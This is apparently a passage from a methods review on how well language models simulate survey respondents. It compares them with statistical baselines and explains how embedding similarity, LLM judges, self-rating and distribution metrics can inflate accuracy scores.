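A stronger baseline uses what researchers already know about the person. The simplest version predicts that the person will give the average answer of their demographic group. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, can use dozens of traits at once.

Miranda and Balbi (2025), in *Simulating Public Opinion*, compared a random forest with two small language models on ten questions from the 2020 American National Election Studies. They described each respondent with up to 25 facts about their demographics, political attitudes and moral views. They trained the forest on two thirds of the respondents and used it to predict the answers of the rest, but did not train the language models on the survey.

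The forest and the main language model, Gemma 3 12B, were about equally accurate for individuals. This is a respectable result for Gemma, which had seen none of the answers used to train the forest, although the text it learned from could have included a public survey from 2020. Gemma's predictions also matched the overall distribution of answers more closely on most topics, but this comparison favors Gemma because a forest that always picks the most likely answer will predict too few unusual ones. A researcher with two thirds of the answers could have used their distribution as a nearly exact estimate for the remaining third.

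A baseline built on wording can predict responses to a question that nobody has answered, which a question average or a random forest cannot do. People tend to give similar answers to questions that mean similar things. A 2014 study by Arnulf and colleagues explained 60 to 86 percent of the variance in answers to a leadership questionnaire from the similarity of its wording. A language model could use the same pattern without any information about the topic or the person.

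In *LLMs as survey respondents*, Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl (2026) gave three language models 20, 50 or 80 percent of each person's answers to two surveys about vehicles and had the models predict the rest. The baseline turned every possible answer into a sentence, such as "I agree that automated cars are safe", and used software to measure how close the sentences were in meaning. It then picked the option closest to one of the person's known answers.

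In the survey about automated cars, all three language models beat the baseline at every level. In the survey about light electric vehicles, Gemini 3.7 Flash had a clear advantage over the baseline with 50 or 80 percent of the answers, GPT-5.6 Luna had one only with 50 percent, and Mistral 4 Small never had one. No model had a clear advantage with 20 percent. At that level, the better version of the baseline preserved the relationships between questions more closely than the language models did, scoring 0.95 on a similarity measure that runs from 0 to 1, compared with 0.87 to 0.91 for the models.

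Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl point out that the data on automated cars, unlike the other data, are public, so recall could explain part of the difference. The topic is also more widely studied. However, when at least half of the answers were known, the data completed by the language models had the same underlying factors as the human data, while the analysis never produced a usable result for the baseline. The language models were therefore using more than similar wording, at least when they had enough of a person's answers.

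### Correlations with 14,000 matched people

*Answering the persona, not the person* tested individual predictions on a larger scale. The researchers drew 500 participants from each of 28 countries in the European Social Survey and described each one with 31 facts: country, nine facts about their circumstances, and 21 personal values, such as how much they care about nature. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini then answered 15 attitude questions as each participant, one question at a time.

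For each question, the researchers correlated the simulated answers with the answers of the same 14,000 people. The 15 correlations averaged 0.28 for Gemini and 0.26 for GPT-5-mini, as mentioned earlier. Because each correlation covers a single question, a model could not raise it by predicting which questions get higher answers. Accurate predictions of how countries or age groups differ could still raise it, so even these low figures partly reflect getting groups right.

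The baseline in this study was the regression described earlier, which was trained on other participants' answers and used the same 31 facts. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.44 with people's answers, so it explained about 19 percent of the variation between people, compared with 8 and 7 percent for the language models.

Correlations also miss any error that is the same for everyone. Across the 15 questions, the mean simulated answer differed from the real mean by an average of 0.44 standard deviations for Gemini and 0.50 for GPT-5-mini. When asked whether most people try to be fair, GPT-5-mini's respondents were more than one standard deviation too trusting.

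The researchers also measured how many separate dimensions of opinion the answers contained. They used the participation ratio, which comes from the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix. For k questions, it can be written as:

participation ratio = k / (1 + (k − 1) × m)

Here m is the average squared correlation across pairs of different questions. For 15 questions, the ratio ranges from 15 when the questions are unrelated (m = 0) to 1 when every answer can be worked out from any other (m = 1).

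The ratio was 9.67 for people, 5.03 for Gemini and 5.31 for GPT-5-mini. Solving the formula for m gives a typical correlation between two questions of about 0.20 among people, 0.38 for Gemini and 0.36 for GPT-5-mini. The simulated answers were more predictable from one another, probably because the models relied on the same few values for many questions. Caring about nature, for example, accounted for 62 percent of the predictable variation in GPT-5-mini's answers about personal responsibility for the climate, compared with 25 percent among people.

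Noise could explain a good part of the gap in dimensions, because random error weakens correlations and so raises the ratio. The study treats the two as separate issues, but the formula connects them. If these Europeans answered only as reliably as the participants in Twin-2K-500 (0.61), the ratio for their underlying attitudes would be about 6 instead of 9.67. The same adjustment, based on GPT-5-mini's consistency when asked again, would lower its ratio to about 4, so a smaller gap would remain.

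### Testing a whole questionnaire

Psychologists often measure an attitude with several related questions and analyse the answers together. Errors in how those answers relate to each other can ruin the analysis even if the answers to each question look right on their own. *Plausible but Not Valid* audited 37 language models on a survey that asked 263 Lithuanian employees 68 questions about work performance, engagement and attitudes to change. Each model simulated 100 of these employees from a profile of their demographics, jobs and workplaces. *Probable but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) revised the scoring and extended the audit to 47 ordinary language models and 14 "decision models", which return a probability for each point on the scale instead of text.

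In the first audit, the simulated answers used too little of the scale. The standard deviation of each respondent's answers across the questionnaire averaged 0.79, compared with 1.19 for real employees. The follow-up found that the answers were also too strongly related to one another, as the table shows for the typical ordinary language model.

| | All 263 people | The 100 people simulated | Median language model |
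|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between questions | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| Variance captured by the strongest single dimension | 28% | 33% | 49% |
| Cronbach's alpha (median of 12 subscales) | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Match with the human factor structure | reference | 0.97 | 0.82 |

The simulated employees answered more consistently than real ones, so their higher Cronbach's alpha is a fault here, although researchers usually treat a high alpha as a sign that a scale is reliable. The audits' main measure of item correlations would not detect this, because it compares only the pattern of the correlations and not their level.

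Factor analysis looks for the few underlying traits that explain the correlations between many questions. *Plausible but Not Valid* compared the factors in simulated and human data using Tucker's φ, which is 1 for identical factors and for which 0.85 is the usual threshold for a fair match. φ also needs a chance baseline, because the analysis pairs the most similar factors before scoring them, which can raise φ even when the factors are unrelated. The paper estimated this baseline by shuffling the question labels 500 times and recalculating φ each time.

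The performance questions gave stronger evidence than the engagement questions, even though their average φ was slightly lower (0.83 versus 0.86). Shuffled performance questions reached only 0.37, and all 30 models with a usable result clearly beat that. Shuffled engagement questions reached 0.76, and ten of the 37 models did no better than chance.

The audits also combined several tests into an overall score from 0 to 1 and compared the models with a Gaussian copula. This statistical method generates artificial data with the same answer shares and correlations between questions as a real sample, without using the meaning of the questions. In the follow-up, a copula fitted to the 163 employees the models did not simulate scored 0.82. The best language model, MiniMax M3, scored 0.81, and the median model scored 0.70. Like the question average, the copula needs real answers to the same questions.

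The human ceiling was also uncertain. Measured against the 100 employees in the main sample, a second sample of 100 real employees scored 0.79 on average, and eight language models scored higher, up to 0.84. Two samples of this size differ so much by chance that the overall score cannot distinguish the best models from real people. Software trained to tell real employees from simulated ones did so almost perfectly for every model in the first audit, but it could not tell the copula's simulated employees from real ones.

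Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also checked predictions for individuals, using the probabilities from the decision models. The baseline forecast for each employee, regardless of profile, was the share of the other 163 employees who gave each answer. All 14 models did worse, with forecast errors 6 to 55 percent larger. Even a regression trained on the same profiles and real answers was only 1 percent better than the baseline, so the profiles contained little information about how a person would answer.

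### Why the direction of small differences is a noisy test

Part of the audits' score is how often a group difference has the same direction in the simulated and real data. It covers eight comparisons, such as managers against other staff, on 12 outcomes. Most of the real differences were small, so even a perfect simulation would often get their direction wrong.

Suppose women in the whole population score 0.1 standard deviations higher than men on some scale. In a sample of 50 women and 50 men, the standard error of the difference is about 0.2, so women come out ahead in only 69 percent of samples. Two independent samples agree on the direction when both are right or both are wrong:

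0.69² + 0.31² ≈ 0.57

Two real surveys of this population would therefore agree only 57 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. If the true difference were 0.5 standard deviations, they would agree about 99 percent of the time.

The follow-up audit shows this effect. It scores group differences by multiplying the share whose direction matches by a penalty for differences of the wrong average size. Answers drawn at random, without any information about the respondent, scored 0.49, while the median language model scored 0.43. Even the second sample of real employees averaged only 0.53, though it was compared with the smaller reference group of 100. To test direction, researchers should count only differences that are large and precisely measured in the human data, as Wang and colleagues did with their five-point minimum.

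Another option is to change only one trait in the persona and measure how far the answers move. In the first audit, switching an employee between a managerial and a non-managerial role moved the answers by 0.49 human standard deviations on average. The real difference between the two groups was 0.46, and the models nearly always got its direction right. Switching gender moved the answers by only 0.06, and the real employees showed no clear gender differences. This is good evidence that the models got the size of these associations about right on average, despite their poor results on other tests. However, researchers cannot check a swap against the same person in real life, and the real gap between managers and other staff may partly reflect differences in age or education.

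### Why agreement between models is not validation

Without human answers to check against, agreement among several models is evidence of accuracy only if the models make different mistakes. *Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026) tested this with six models from four families, each answering 60 questions from international opinion surveys as randomly chosen people from 12 countries. Across all estimates, 58 percent of the variance in the errors was common to the six models. A researcher cannot detect this shared error by comparing the models, because it moves all their estimates in the same direction.

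Some errors that models share cancel out when two countries are compared. Suppose 40 percent of Germans and 30 percent of Japanese people agree with a statement, and every model estimates 55 and 45 percent. Both estimates are 15 points too high, but the 10-point gap between the countries is correct. Zerhoudi found that 65 percent of the shared error variance was the same for every country. To test this, he estimated each question's shared error from seven countries and subtracted it from the estimates for the other five. This reduced the average error in those five from 19.4 to 12.9 percentage points but left the disagreement between models unchanged.

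Comparisons benefited less than one might expect from the 65 percent. The average error fell only from 19.9 points for single countries to 16.6 points for differences between two countries, because a difference contains the country-specific errors of both. Errors cancel only if they have the same direction and size in each group. In the simulated poll by Morris and colleagues, the opposite errors for Democrats and Republicans would add up in a comparison of the parties.

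Disagreement between models is still a useful warning. Zerhoudi called an estimate invalid if it was off by more than 10 points even after allowing for sampling error. An invalid comparison of two countries had more disagreement than a valid one 87 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for single-country estimates. But agreement was weak evidence that a comparison was valid. Of the comparisons with a clear verdict, 64 percent were invalid, and this fell only to 55 percent after setting aside the fifth of all comparisons with the most disagreement.

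Averaging the answers of several models can make a simulation worse. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, the averaged answers of all 37 models scored lower overall than any single model's, because averaging removed much of the variation between people.

Repeating a simulation with the same model is even weaker evidence of accuracy. *Answering the persona, not the person* put the same questions to GPT-5-mini three times for 1,000 of the personas. About 83 percent of the variance in its answers came from stable differences between personas. That would be a good result for a human questionnaire, but a model can be consistently wrong.

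Jahn, Klinke, Guhl and Murr compared consistency and accuracy directly by repeating a survey on plant-based meat in three weekly waves. They collected three human samples and generated 21 simulated ones with ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini, according to *Consistently Wrong*, a summary by CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break (2026). The human samples passed 87 percent of the checks for consistency between waves. The simulated samples passed 59 percent when the model produced respondents in simple batches, 75 percent when it built them up one after another, and 86 percent when it first created a varied set of personas and then expanded them.

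The last method was almost as consistent as real people. But average agreement with the human answers stayed below 0.50 in nearly every simulated condition, and the better methods improved agreement much less than they improved consistency. Demographics and broad preferences were the easiest results to reproduce from week to week, while relationships between variables were among the least stable.

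## How software scores simulated answers, and where the scores are inflated

Researchers with thousands of written answers usually use software to turn them into numbers. A program can measure how similar a simulated answer is to a real one, an LLM judge can compare the two, or a model can convert its own written answer into a rating. When the answers are already numbers, researchers often compare how the simulated and real answers are distributed across the options. Each of these four methods can give a poor simulation a high score.

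### Similarity of text embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers, often a thousand or more, that a neural network computes from a text. The network is trained to give texts with related meanings similar lists, so the list for "The library shuts too early" should be closer to the list for "They ought to open it in the evenings" than to the list for "I'd like a new swimming pool".

To compare a simulated answer with a real one, the researcher runs both through the same embedding model and calculates the cosine similarity of the two lists, a and b:

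cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the products, and the bottom removes the effect of the lists' overall size. The result is 1 if the lists have the same proportions and around 0 if they have nothing in common. The simulation's overall score is the average over all pairs of answers. This method takes little computation and needs no rating instructions, but two answers to the same question tend to score as similar whatever opinions they express.

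### The topic effect

Suppose a town asks about library funding and two residents write:

> The library deserves more money from the town.

> The library deserves less money from the town.

The two residents disagree completely but share six of the eight different words they use, an overlap of 0.75. A third resident who writes "Yes, fund it properly" agrees with the first but shares no words with either.

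*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) measured the same pattern in a larger set of sentences. Reversed statements had an average word overlap of 0.715 with the original, compared with 0.062 for faithful rewordings. People usually reverse a statement by adding or swapping a word, but write a new sentence when they restate it.

Embeddings do better than word counts because they can link "fund" with "money", but their similarity scores still depend heavily on topic. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compared two long sentences about research grants, one saying that funding "may" be available and the other that it "may very well" be. Their similarity was 0.96, and negating one raised it to 0.98. According to *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025), part of the problem is how researchers define similarity. The definition it examines gives two texts 0.2 just for being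 on the same topic and doesn't account for negation.

Vera Pichardo (2026), in *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data*, gives an example from a customer survey. Software compared the answer "Maybe. It depends on whether they have what I need" with five statements representing the ratings 1 to 5. The best match scored 0.895 and the worst 0.812. A reader who saw only the 0.812 might mistake it for a strong match.

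Some embedding models can partly distinguish an opinion from its reversal. Tests can understate this ability if every reversed sentence shares many words with the original and every faithful one shares few. When *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* balanced the amount of shared wording, embedding models scored between 0.44 and 0.815 at telling agreement from reversal, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A researcher still has to test the chosen model on the survey's own subject.

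### The random-pairing control

Scoring each simulated answer twice corrects for the topic effect. The first score compares it with the answer of the person it stands for, and the second compares it with answers to the same question from randomly chosen real people. The gain is the first average minus the second. If simulated answers average 0.74 against the right person and 0.71 against random people, the gain is 0.03, and the other 0.71 comes from what all answers to the question have in common.

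The random-pair average can also serve as the zero point of a normalised score. If random pairs score 0.71, the simulation scores 0.74, and people's own two answers to the same question score 0.80, the simulation has achieved 0.03 of a possible 0.09, or a third. Repeating the random pairing several hundred times shows how large a gain could arise by chance. Ahn and colleagues applied the same idea to numerical answers by reassigning each twin's answers to another participant.

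The choice of random people determines what the gain measures. If the researcher draws them from the whole sample, a simulation can show a gain by writing as a typical pensioner for pensioners and a typical student for students. Drawing them from people of the same age, sex and education as the real respondent removes most of that advantage, so the gain better reflects what the simulation captured about the individual.

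The control does not detect reversed opinions. A simulated answer might mention the retired woman's concern, the library's opening hours, but conclude that the town should cut those hours. It would probably still score higher against her answer than against most other people's, so a researcher also needs to check whether both answers take the same side.

### Two studies that scored simulated text

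In *Design and Evaluation of Generative Agent-based Platform for Human-Assistant Interaction Research* (2025), Xuan, Wu and colleagues used their platform, GIDEA, to re-run ten published studies of how people use voice assistants, with GPT-4o playing both the assistant and the participants. They report an average similarity of 0.88 between the original and simulated results, and interpret this as high accuracy in reproducing the studies' findings.

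This figure compares summaries of findings, not participants' own answers. For each of 25 research questions, GPT-4o wrote one summary of the findings in the published paper and another of the simulated conversations and questionnaires, using the same prompt for both. An embedding model then compared the two summaries. Their shared subject, format and author raise the score whether or not the findings agree. For example, a summary reporting that users welcomed interruptions could score high against one reporting that they resented them.

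The evaluation gives no score for mismatched summaries. A tougher baseline would be GPT-4o's answers to each research question without any simulation. If those answers also scored about 0.88, the score would be no evidence that the simulated participants had contributed anything. In one of the ten replications, the simulated interviewer received some of the published study's findings as topics to raise, namely features of meaningful conversation such as trust and humour.

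The more detailed comparisons by Xuan and colleagues are better evidence than the average of 0.88, which doesn't show where simulated and real participants differed. In one study, both real and simulated participants imagined an ideal assistant as more agreeable, conscientious and emotionally stable than themselves. In another, simulated users responded to an assistant's unprompted remarks more often than real users did at most hours of the day. In a third, simulated users described the assistant with a narrower range of metaphors than real users did.

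*What Would GPT Click* (Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic, 2026) compared what real and simulated participants wrote. It used 12 studies in which 3,431 people looked at a picture of a website, an app or a diagram, chose where they would click first, and answered follow-up questions. In the main simulation, GPT-4.1 received a description of each study's whole sample and produced all the answers together.

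GPT's written answers were much closer to one another than to people's. The semantic similarity between real and simulated answers, measured with embeddings, averaged 0.70. Their lexical similarity, which compares how often each word occurs and gives less weight to common words, averaged 0.21. When Kuric and colleagues repeated the simulation with other settings and a newer model, GPT-5.2, the new answers had a semantic similarity of 0.86 to 0.96 with those from the main simulation and a lexical similarity of 0.34 to 0.43.

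Even the 0.70 overstates how similar individual answers were, because it compares the average embedding of all simulated answers with the average embedding of all real ones. Averaging removes the differences between people and leaves mainly the shared topic. The study's other figures allow a rough estimate for individual answers. Two real answers to the same question had an average similarity of 0.24, and two simulated ones had 0.30. For embeddings of equal length and large samples, this gives:

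average similarity of a simulated and a real answer ≈ 0.70 × √(0.24 × 0.30) ≈ 0.19

By this estimate, a simulated answer was slightly less similar to a real person's answer than another real person's would have been. The estimate is approximate because the published figures are averages over many questions. Raw similarity scores also depend on the embedding model. One model gave the worst-matching statement in the customer survey a score of 0.81, while with another, real people's answers to the same question had an average similarity of 0.24.

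The averaged score also falls only slightly when the simulated answers become less varied. When GPT-4.1 simulated participants one at a time from individual profiles, the average similarity among its answers rose from 0.30 to 0.70, and nearly all of its simulated people clicked on the same spot. But semantic similarity to the real answers fell only from 0.70 to 0.61.

On the rating questions, simulated answers peaked at the highest or second-highest score almost regardless of what the question asked. The share of real people choosing 7 had a standard deviation of about 23 percentage points across questions, compared with 9 in the simulation. For the share choosing 1, the standard deviations were 8 points and 0.5. Across all closed questions, the simulation got the most popular answer right only half the time, even though the average spread of answers within a question was about the same as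 among people. A researcher who pooled all the questions before checking the spread would miss this.

Kuric and colleagues work for UXtweak, a company whose platform runs studies with real participants, so unlike firms that sell simulations, they have a commercial interest in simulated respondents being found unreliable.

### LLM judges

An LLM judge takes the survey question, both answers and a set of instructions, and returns a score or a label such as "same position". Unlike cosine similarity, it can directly assess whether two people agree, so a capable judge should give the two library answers the lowest score for agreement.

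Scores depend heavily on the judge's instructions. A judge told to rate only "similarity" may reasonably give the library answers a high score, since both are about the town's spending on the same building. Separate scores for position, reasons and level of detail make it clearer what a high score means. Short answers are also hard to score. Real participants often write little more than "It's good", so the judge must infer what they meant, and its inference may resemble the simulating model's.

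The random-pairing control also works for judges. The researcher gives the judge an unlabeled mix of simulated answers paired with the right person, simulated answers paired with random people, and real answers with their meaning reversed. If correct pairs average 3.8 out of 5 and random pairs average 3.6, the 3.8 mostly reflects staying on topic. High scores for reversed answers would show that the judge's scores don't depend on the opinions expressed. Swapping the order of the two texts is another easy check. These tests can expose a bad judge, but passing them doesn't show that human raters would give the same scores.

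An experiment on ratings suggests that choosing a judge from a different company than the model that wrote the answers helps less than one might expect.

### Models that rate their own answers

Simulated respondents asked for a number often give too many answers from the middle of the scale. In *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*, Maier, Rismal and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash how likely various shoppers were to buy new personal-care products. Both models usually answered 3, while most real shoppers answered 4 or 5.

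One alternative is to have the model answer in words first. A second prompt then gives the same model this text, tells it to act as an expert on rating scales, and asks for a number from 1 to 5. Because the same model writes and scores the answer, the text and the number will still match even if the model associates a "4" with unusual wording.

Vera Pichardo tested whether this circularity distorts the ratings. The test used 69 human-written survey answers on subjects such as satisfaction, trust and value, each with an expected rating. Claude Haiku 4.5 then answered the same questions in five styles, from blunt to detailed, with instructions on how positive or negative to be. This produced 345 texts, each with an intended rating. Claude rated its own texts, GPT-4o rated them as a control, and a third method rated them using embeddings.

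| Rater of Claude's texts | Exact match with intended rating | Within one point | Average error | Variance of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 73% | 100% | −0.23 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 100% | −0.15 | 0.23 |
| Embeddings | 50% | 90% | +0.08 | 0.87 |

Claude rated its own answers 0.23 points below the expected ratings, so it did not inflate their scores. GPT-4o also rated them too low, and the two models gave the same rating to 86 percent of the texts. Therefore, at most 0.08 points of the gap can come from Claude rating its own work. The rest comes from a tendency both models share, or from Claude writing texts that were more negative than instructed. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations because no human rated the new texts. One researcher set all the expected ratings, and about a fifth of the original 69 were debatable.

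The LLMs' errors are differences from the intended ratings, so their small variance means that the LLMs were more consistently close to those ratings than the embeddings were. Vera Pichardo interprets the small variance as false precision, but that does not follow from these data. The variance would be misleading only if the intended ratings were wrong in the same way as the LLMs' ratings.

A constant error of −0.23 would not change demographic associations, but Claude's error varied with the intended rating. It was near zero at the ends of the scale and −0.66 for answers meant as a 2, which could change the shape of a distribution. If the true ratings were spread evenly across the five points, random errors as variable as those of the embeddings would reduce a correlation by about 17 percent, and errors as variable as Claude's would reduce it by 5 percent.

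Writing style could also create false correlations. Claude's ratings differed from the embedding-based ones by an average of 0.46 points for the detailed style and 0.20 for the informal one, though this gap between styles could be due to chance in this experiment. If it is real, and a model writes in more detail when simulating graduates, the scoring method would create a false correlation between education and opinion.

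### What "90 percent of human reliability" measures

The embedding-based ratings in that experiment use semantic similarity rating, a method that Maier and colleagues introduced. They wrote a short anchor statement for each point on a five-point scale of how likely the shopper is to buy. Software calculates the similarity between the simulated shopper's written answer and each anchor, subtracts the lowest similarity from all five, and divides each result by their sum, so that the five results add up to 100 percent.

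| Rating | Similarity to anchor | Share without subtraction | Share with subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 19% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.82 | 19% | 8% |
| 3 | 0.84 | 20% | 17% |
| 4 | 0.90 | 21% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.88 | 21% | 33% |
| **Average rating** | | 3.1 | 4.0 |

All five anchors are about buying the product, so the answer resembles all of them. Without the subtraction, this shared topic would make almost every answer look neutral. The wording of the anchors also affects accuracy. In a small pilot by Vera Pichardo, lively anchors, such as complaints about a frustrating experience, produced the right rating for 82 percent of answers, compared with 53 percent for anchors in formal survey language. Adding the survey question to every anchor lowered the figure from 82 to 65 percent because it made the anchors more alike.

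Maier and colleagues, who work for PyMC Labs and Colgate-Palmolive, tested the method on the 57 product surveys mentioned earlier. They report that it achieves 90 percent of human test-retest reliability, although nobody in these surveys answered twice. To estimate how well a repeated survey would agree with the first, they split each survey's participants into two random halves and correlated the 57 average ratings from one half with those from the other. They repeated this for 2,000 splits and used the average correlation as the ceiling. The 90 percent is the correlation between simulated and real average product ratings, divided by that ceiling. They call this ratio ρ, although it is not a Spearman correlation.

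GPT-4o's simulated averages correlated at 0.72 with the averages of all real participants. Together with the 90 percent score, this implies a ceiling of roughly 0.75. Random error lowers this ceiling, as it lowers people's test-retest consistency, so a perfect simulation would score √0.75 / 0.75, or about 115 percent. On the same assumptions, a score of 90 percent means a correlation of about 0.78 with the true averages.

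That is a good result for products that real shoppers rated very similarly, with averages close to 4.0. GPT-4o also beat a strong baseline, a decision-tree model trained on half of the surveys using shoppers' demographics and each product's category, price tier and source. The baseline reached 65 percent on the other half, compared with 88 percent for GPT-4o. Part of GPT-4o's advantage came from seeing the full product description, which the baseline lacked.

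The figure measures only how the products compare, not individual shoppers' choices or the average rating, which was 3.77 in the simulation. The models reproduced some demographic patterns. GPT-4o's simulated younger and older shoppers were less interested than its middle-aged ones, as in the real surveys, and in both models' simulations people with money problems were less willing to buy. The models did less well on gender and region, although these made little difference among real shoppers.

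Maier and colleagues adjusted their anchors by hand on the same 57 surveys they used to test the method, so it might do worse on new ones. With Gemini, having the model rate its own text worked about as well as semantic similarity rating for purchase intent (92 percent against 91). On questions about how relevant a product was to the simulated shopper, Gemini's self-rating reached 91 percent, while semantic similarity rating with newly written anchors reached 82 percent.

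### Similarity of answer distributions

For closed questions, the input can be as simple as the percentage of each sample that chose each answer. Software combines the differences into one score, usually between 0 and 1, but the result depends heavily on the formula. Writing P for the simulated shares, Q for the real ones and M for the average of the two, three common measures are:

- Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) similarity, which adds up the shares from the lowest answer to the highest and subtracts the largest gap between the two running totals from 1
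- Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) = ½ Σ P log₂(P / M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q / M), which researchers often report as 1 − JSD
- chi-square divergence (χ²) = Σ (P − Q)² / Q, which becomes a score between 0 and 1 as 1 / (1 + χ²)

In the invented example below, the last column is a baseline that gives every answer an equal share.

| | Real people | Simulation | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Often | 60% | 50% | 33.3% |
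| Sometimes | 38% | 30% | 33.3% |
| Never | 2% | 20% | 33.3% |
| **KS similarity** | | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| **1 − JSD** | | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| **1 / (1 + χ²)** | | 0.38 | 0.17 |

A score of 0.93 is less impressive than it looks, because giving every answer an equal share, which requires no knowledge of the subject, scores 0.85. The chi-square score is much lower because it divides each squared difference by the real share. The simulation gives "never" ten times its real share, and that one answer accounts for 98 percent of χ².

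*A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of contrast in real data. Six language models estimated how 20 practitioners had answered a survey about security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's computers for attacks. Measured by 1 − JSD, the models' estimates were close to one another and to the practitioners' answers, but the chi-square score showed large mismatches for most models, which had given too much weight to answers that few practitioners chose. Each model produced almost the same distribution across ten runs, so random variation does not explain the errors.

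The chi-square score can also be too harsh. In a sample of 20 people, each person counts for 5 percent, so a small sampling error in a rare answer has a large effect on the score. If 10 percent of all practitioners would choose an answer, there is a 12 percent chance that none of the 20 does, and the formula then divides by zero. Listing the error for each answer, with an interval that reflects the size of the human sample, avoids having to choose between a lenient score and a harsh one.

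In another test, Giarimpampa and colleagues asked the same models to answer as six individual experts. They estimated chance agreement by shuffling answers among respondents, which is the random-pairing control applied to closed questions. Agreement between models and experts was low and usually zero, though the six experts also disagreed widely with one another. In a third test, on annual industry surveys from 2017 to 2025, even 1 − JSD was low, and the simulated shares hardly followed year-to-year changes.

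A change that brings simulated distributions closer to real ones can also make the simulation worse at predicting which products people rate higher. When Maier and colleagues removed all demographic details from Gemini's prompts, KS similarity rose from 0.80 to 0.91, because the simulated shoppers now mostly answered 4 or 5, as real ones do. But they did so for nearly every product, and the correlation with the real product averages fell from 91 percent of the ceiling to 16 percent, or from 92 to 50 percent with the best set of anchors for each version. Real shoppers rated the 57 products so similarly that predicting the average distribution of earlier surveys for each new product would probably have matched the distributions well without any model.

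## How automated judges compare with human raters

An LLM judge can pass every check in the previous section and still accept answers that people would reject. To detect this, researchers have to give the same texts to the judge and to human raters. The results vary widely by task, and in some comparisons the human ratings may not be a reliable standard.

### A direct test on simulated interview answers

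In *AlignSurvey*, Lin, Yuan and colleagues (2025) had both LLMs and human experts evaluate simulated answers to real interview questions. The data included 161 interviews that social scientists conducted in China about "common prosperity", the government's goal of spreading wealth more evenly. Each simulating model received an interviewee's demographic profile and the last five turns of the conversation, then wrote the next answer. Three LLM judges (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-Max) compared this answer with the real one and scored it from 1 to 5 on naturalness, style, and consistency with the real answer's main points.

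To check the LLM judges, three experts read pairs of simulated answers to the same prompt and chose the one they preferred overall. The experts agreed with one another fairly well (κ = 0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement), and their combined judgements correlated with the LLM judges' scores at ρ = 0.73. The LLM judges could tell better answers from worse ones reasonably well.

This design can't show whether the judges were too generous. An expert who picks the better of two answers may consider both poor, and Lin and colleagues did not compare average human scores with average judge scores. An overall preference may also reflect how fluent an answer is rather than how closely it matches what the person said.

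The judges gave GPT-4o's simulated answers an average of 3.45 for naturalness but only 2.89 for consistency with the real answer. Their instructions define a 3 as an answer with "significant problems or omissions". The score in one example published with the instructions looks too harsh. The real respondent had said that pay in the internet industry had barely changed in two years. The simulated answer made the same point in other words but received only a 3 for consistency, with the comment that it lacked specific examples.

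The other comparisons below come from different tasks: programming feedback, website recommendations, customer-service calls, imitated chat messages, meetings, tutoring and news summaries. They show the kinds of error a judge can make, but its error rate on programming feedback may be quite different from its error rate on survey answers.

### How a lenient judge inflates the result

Suppose a judge decides whether each simulated answer matches the real person's answer well enough to count as good. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describe such a judge with two numbers. The first, q1, is the probability that it accepts an answer that human raters consider good. The second, q0, is the probability that it rejects one that they consider bad. If θ is the true share of good answers, the share that the judge reports as good will on average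 be:

reported share = q1 × θ + (1 − q0) × (1 − θ)

The first term is the share of all answers that are good and accepted by the judge, and the second is the share that are bad but accepted. With q1 = 0.96, q0 = 0.25 and θ = 0.40, the reported share is 0.96 × 0.40 + 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.384 + 0.450 = 0.834. A simulation that gets 40 percent of its answers right appears to get 83 percent right, and more than half of the answers the judge accepts are bad.

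A researcher who knows both probabilities can solve the formula for θ:

θ = (reported share + q0 − 1) / (q1 + q0 − 1)

In the example, this gives (0.834 + 0.25 − 1) / (0.96 + 0.25 − 1) = 0.084 / 0.21 = 0.40.

Because the divisor is so small, any error in the inputs grows almost fivefold. Rounding the reported share to 0.83 lowers the answer to 0.38. If the researcher assumed a q0 of 0.20 instead of 0.25, the estimate would fall to 0.21, and a q0 of 0.30 would raise it to 0.52. If q1 and q0 add up to exactly 1, the judge accepts good and bad answers equally often, so its verdicts contain no information about θ and the formula divides by zero.

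An imperfect judge can also report too low a share of good answers. The table compares the judge from the example with a better one that accepts 90 percent of good answers and rejects 70 percent of bad ones.

| True share of good answers | Reported, q1 = 0.96 and q0 = 0.25 | Reported, q1 = 0.90 and q0 = 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.77 | 0.36 |
| 0.40 | 0.83 | 0.54 |
| 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.87 |

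The better judge overstates the share of good answers when it is below 0.75 and understates it when it is above. At 0.75, the bad answers that it wrongly accepts (0.30 × 0.25) exactly balance the good ones that it wrongly rejects (0.10 × 0.75). In general, the error changes sign at:

θ = (1 − q0) / (2 − q0 − q1)

The more lenient judge overstates the true share whenever that share is below about 0.95, so it overrates almost any simulation. It also understates the differences between simulations. If the true share rose from 0.10 to 0.75, the reported share would rise only from 0.77 to 0.91.

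The same formula applies when a judge labels the content of answers, where errors can distort demographic associations. Suppose 60 percent of older residents and 40 percent of younger ones mention the library's opening hours. A judge with the first pair of error rates would find mentions in 88 percent of the older group's answers and 83 percent of the younger group's. Any real gap shrinks to q1 + q0 − 1 times its size, so the 20-point gap becomes about 4 points. With the better judge, it would be 12 points.

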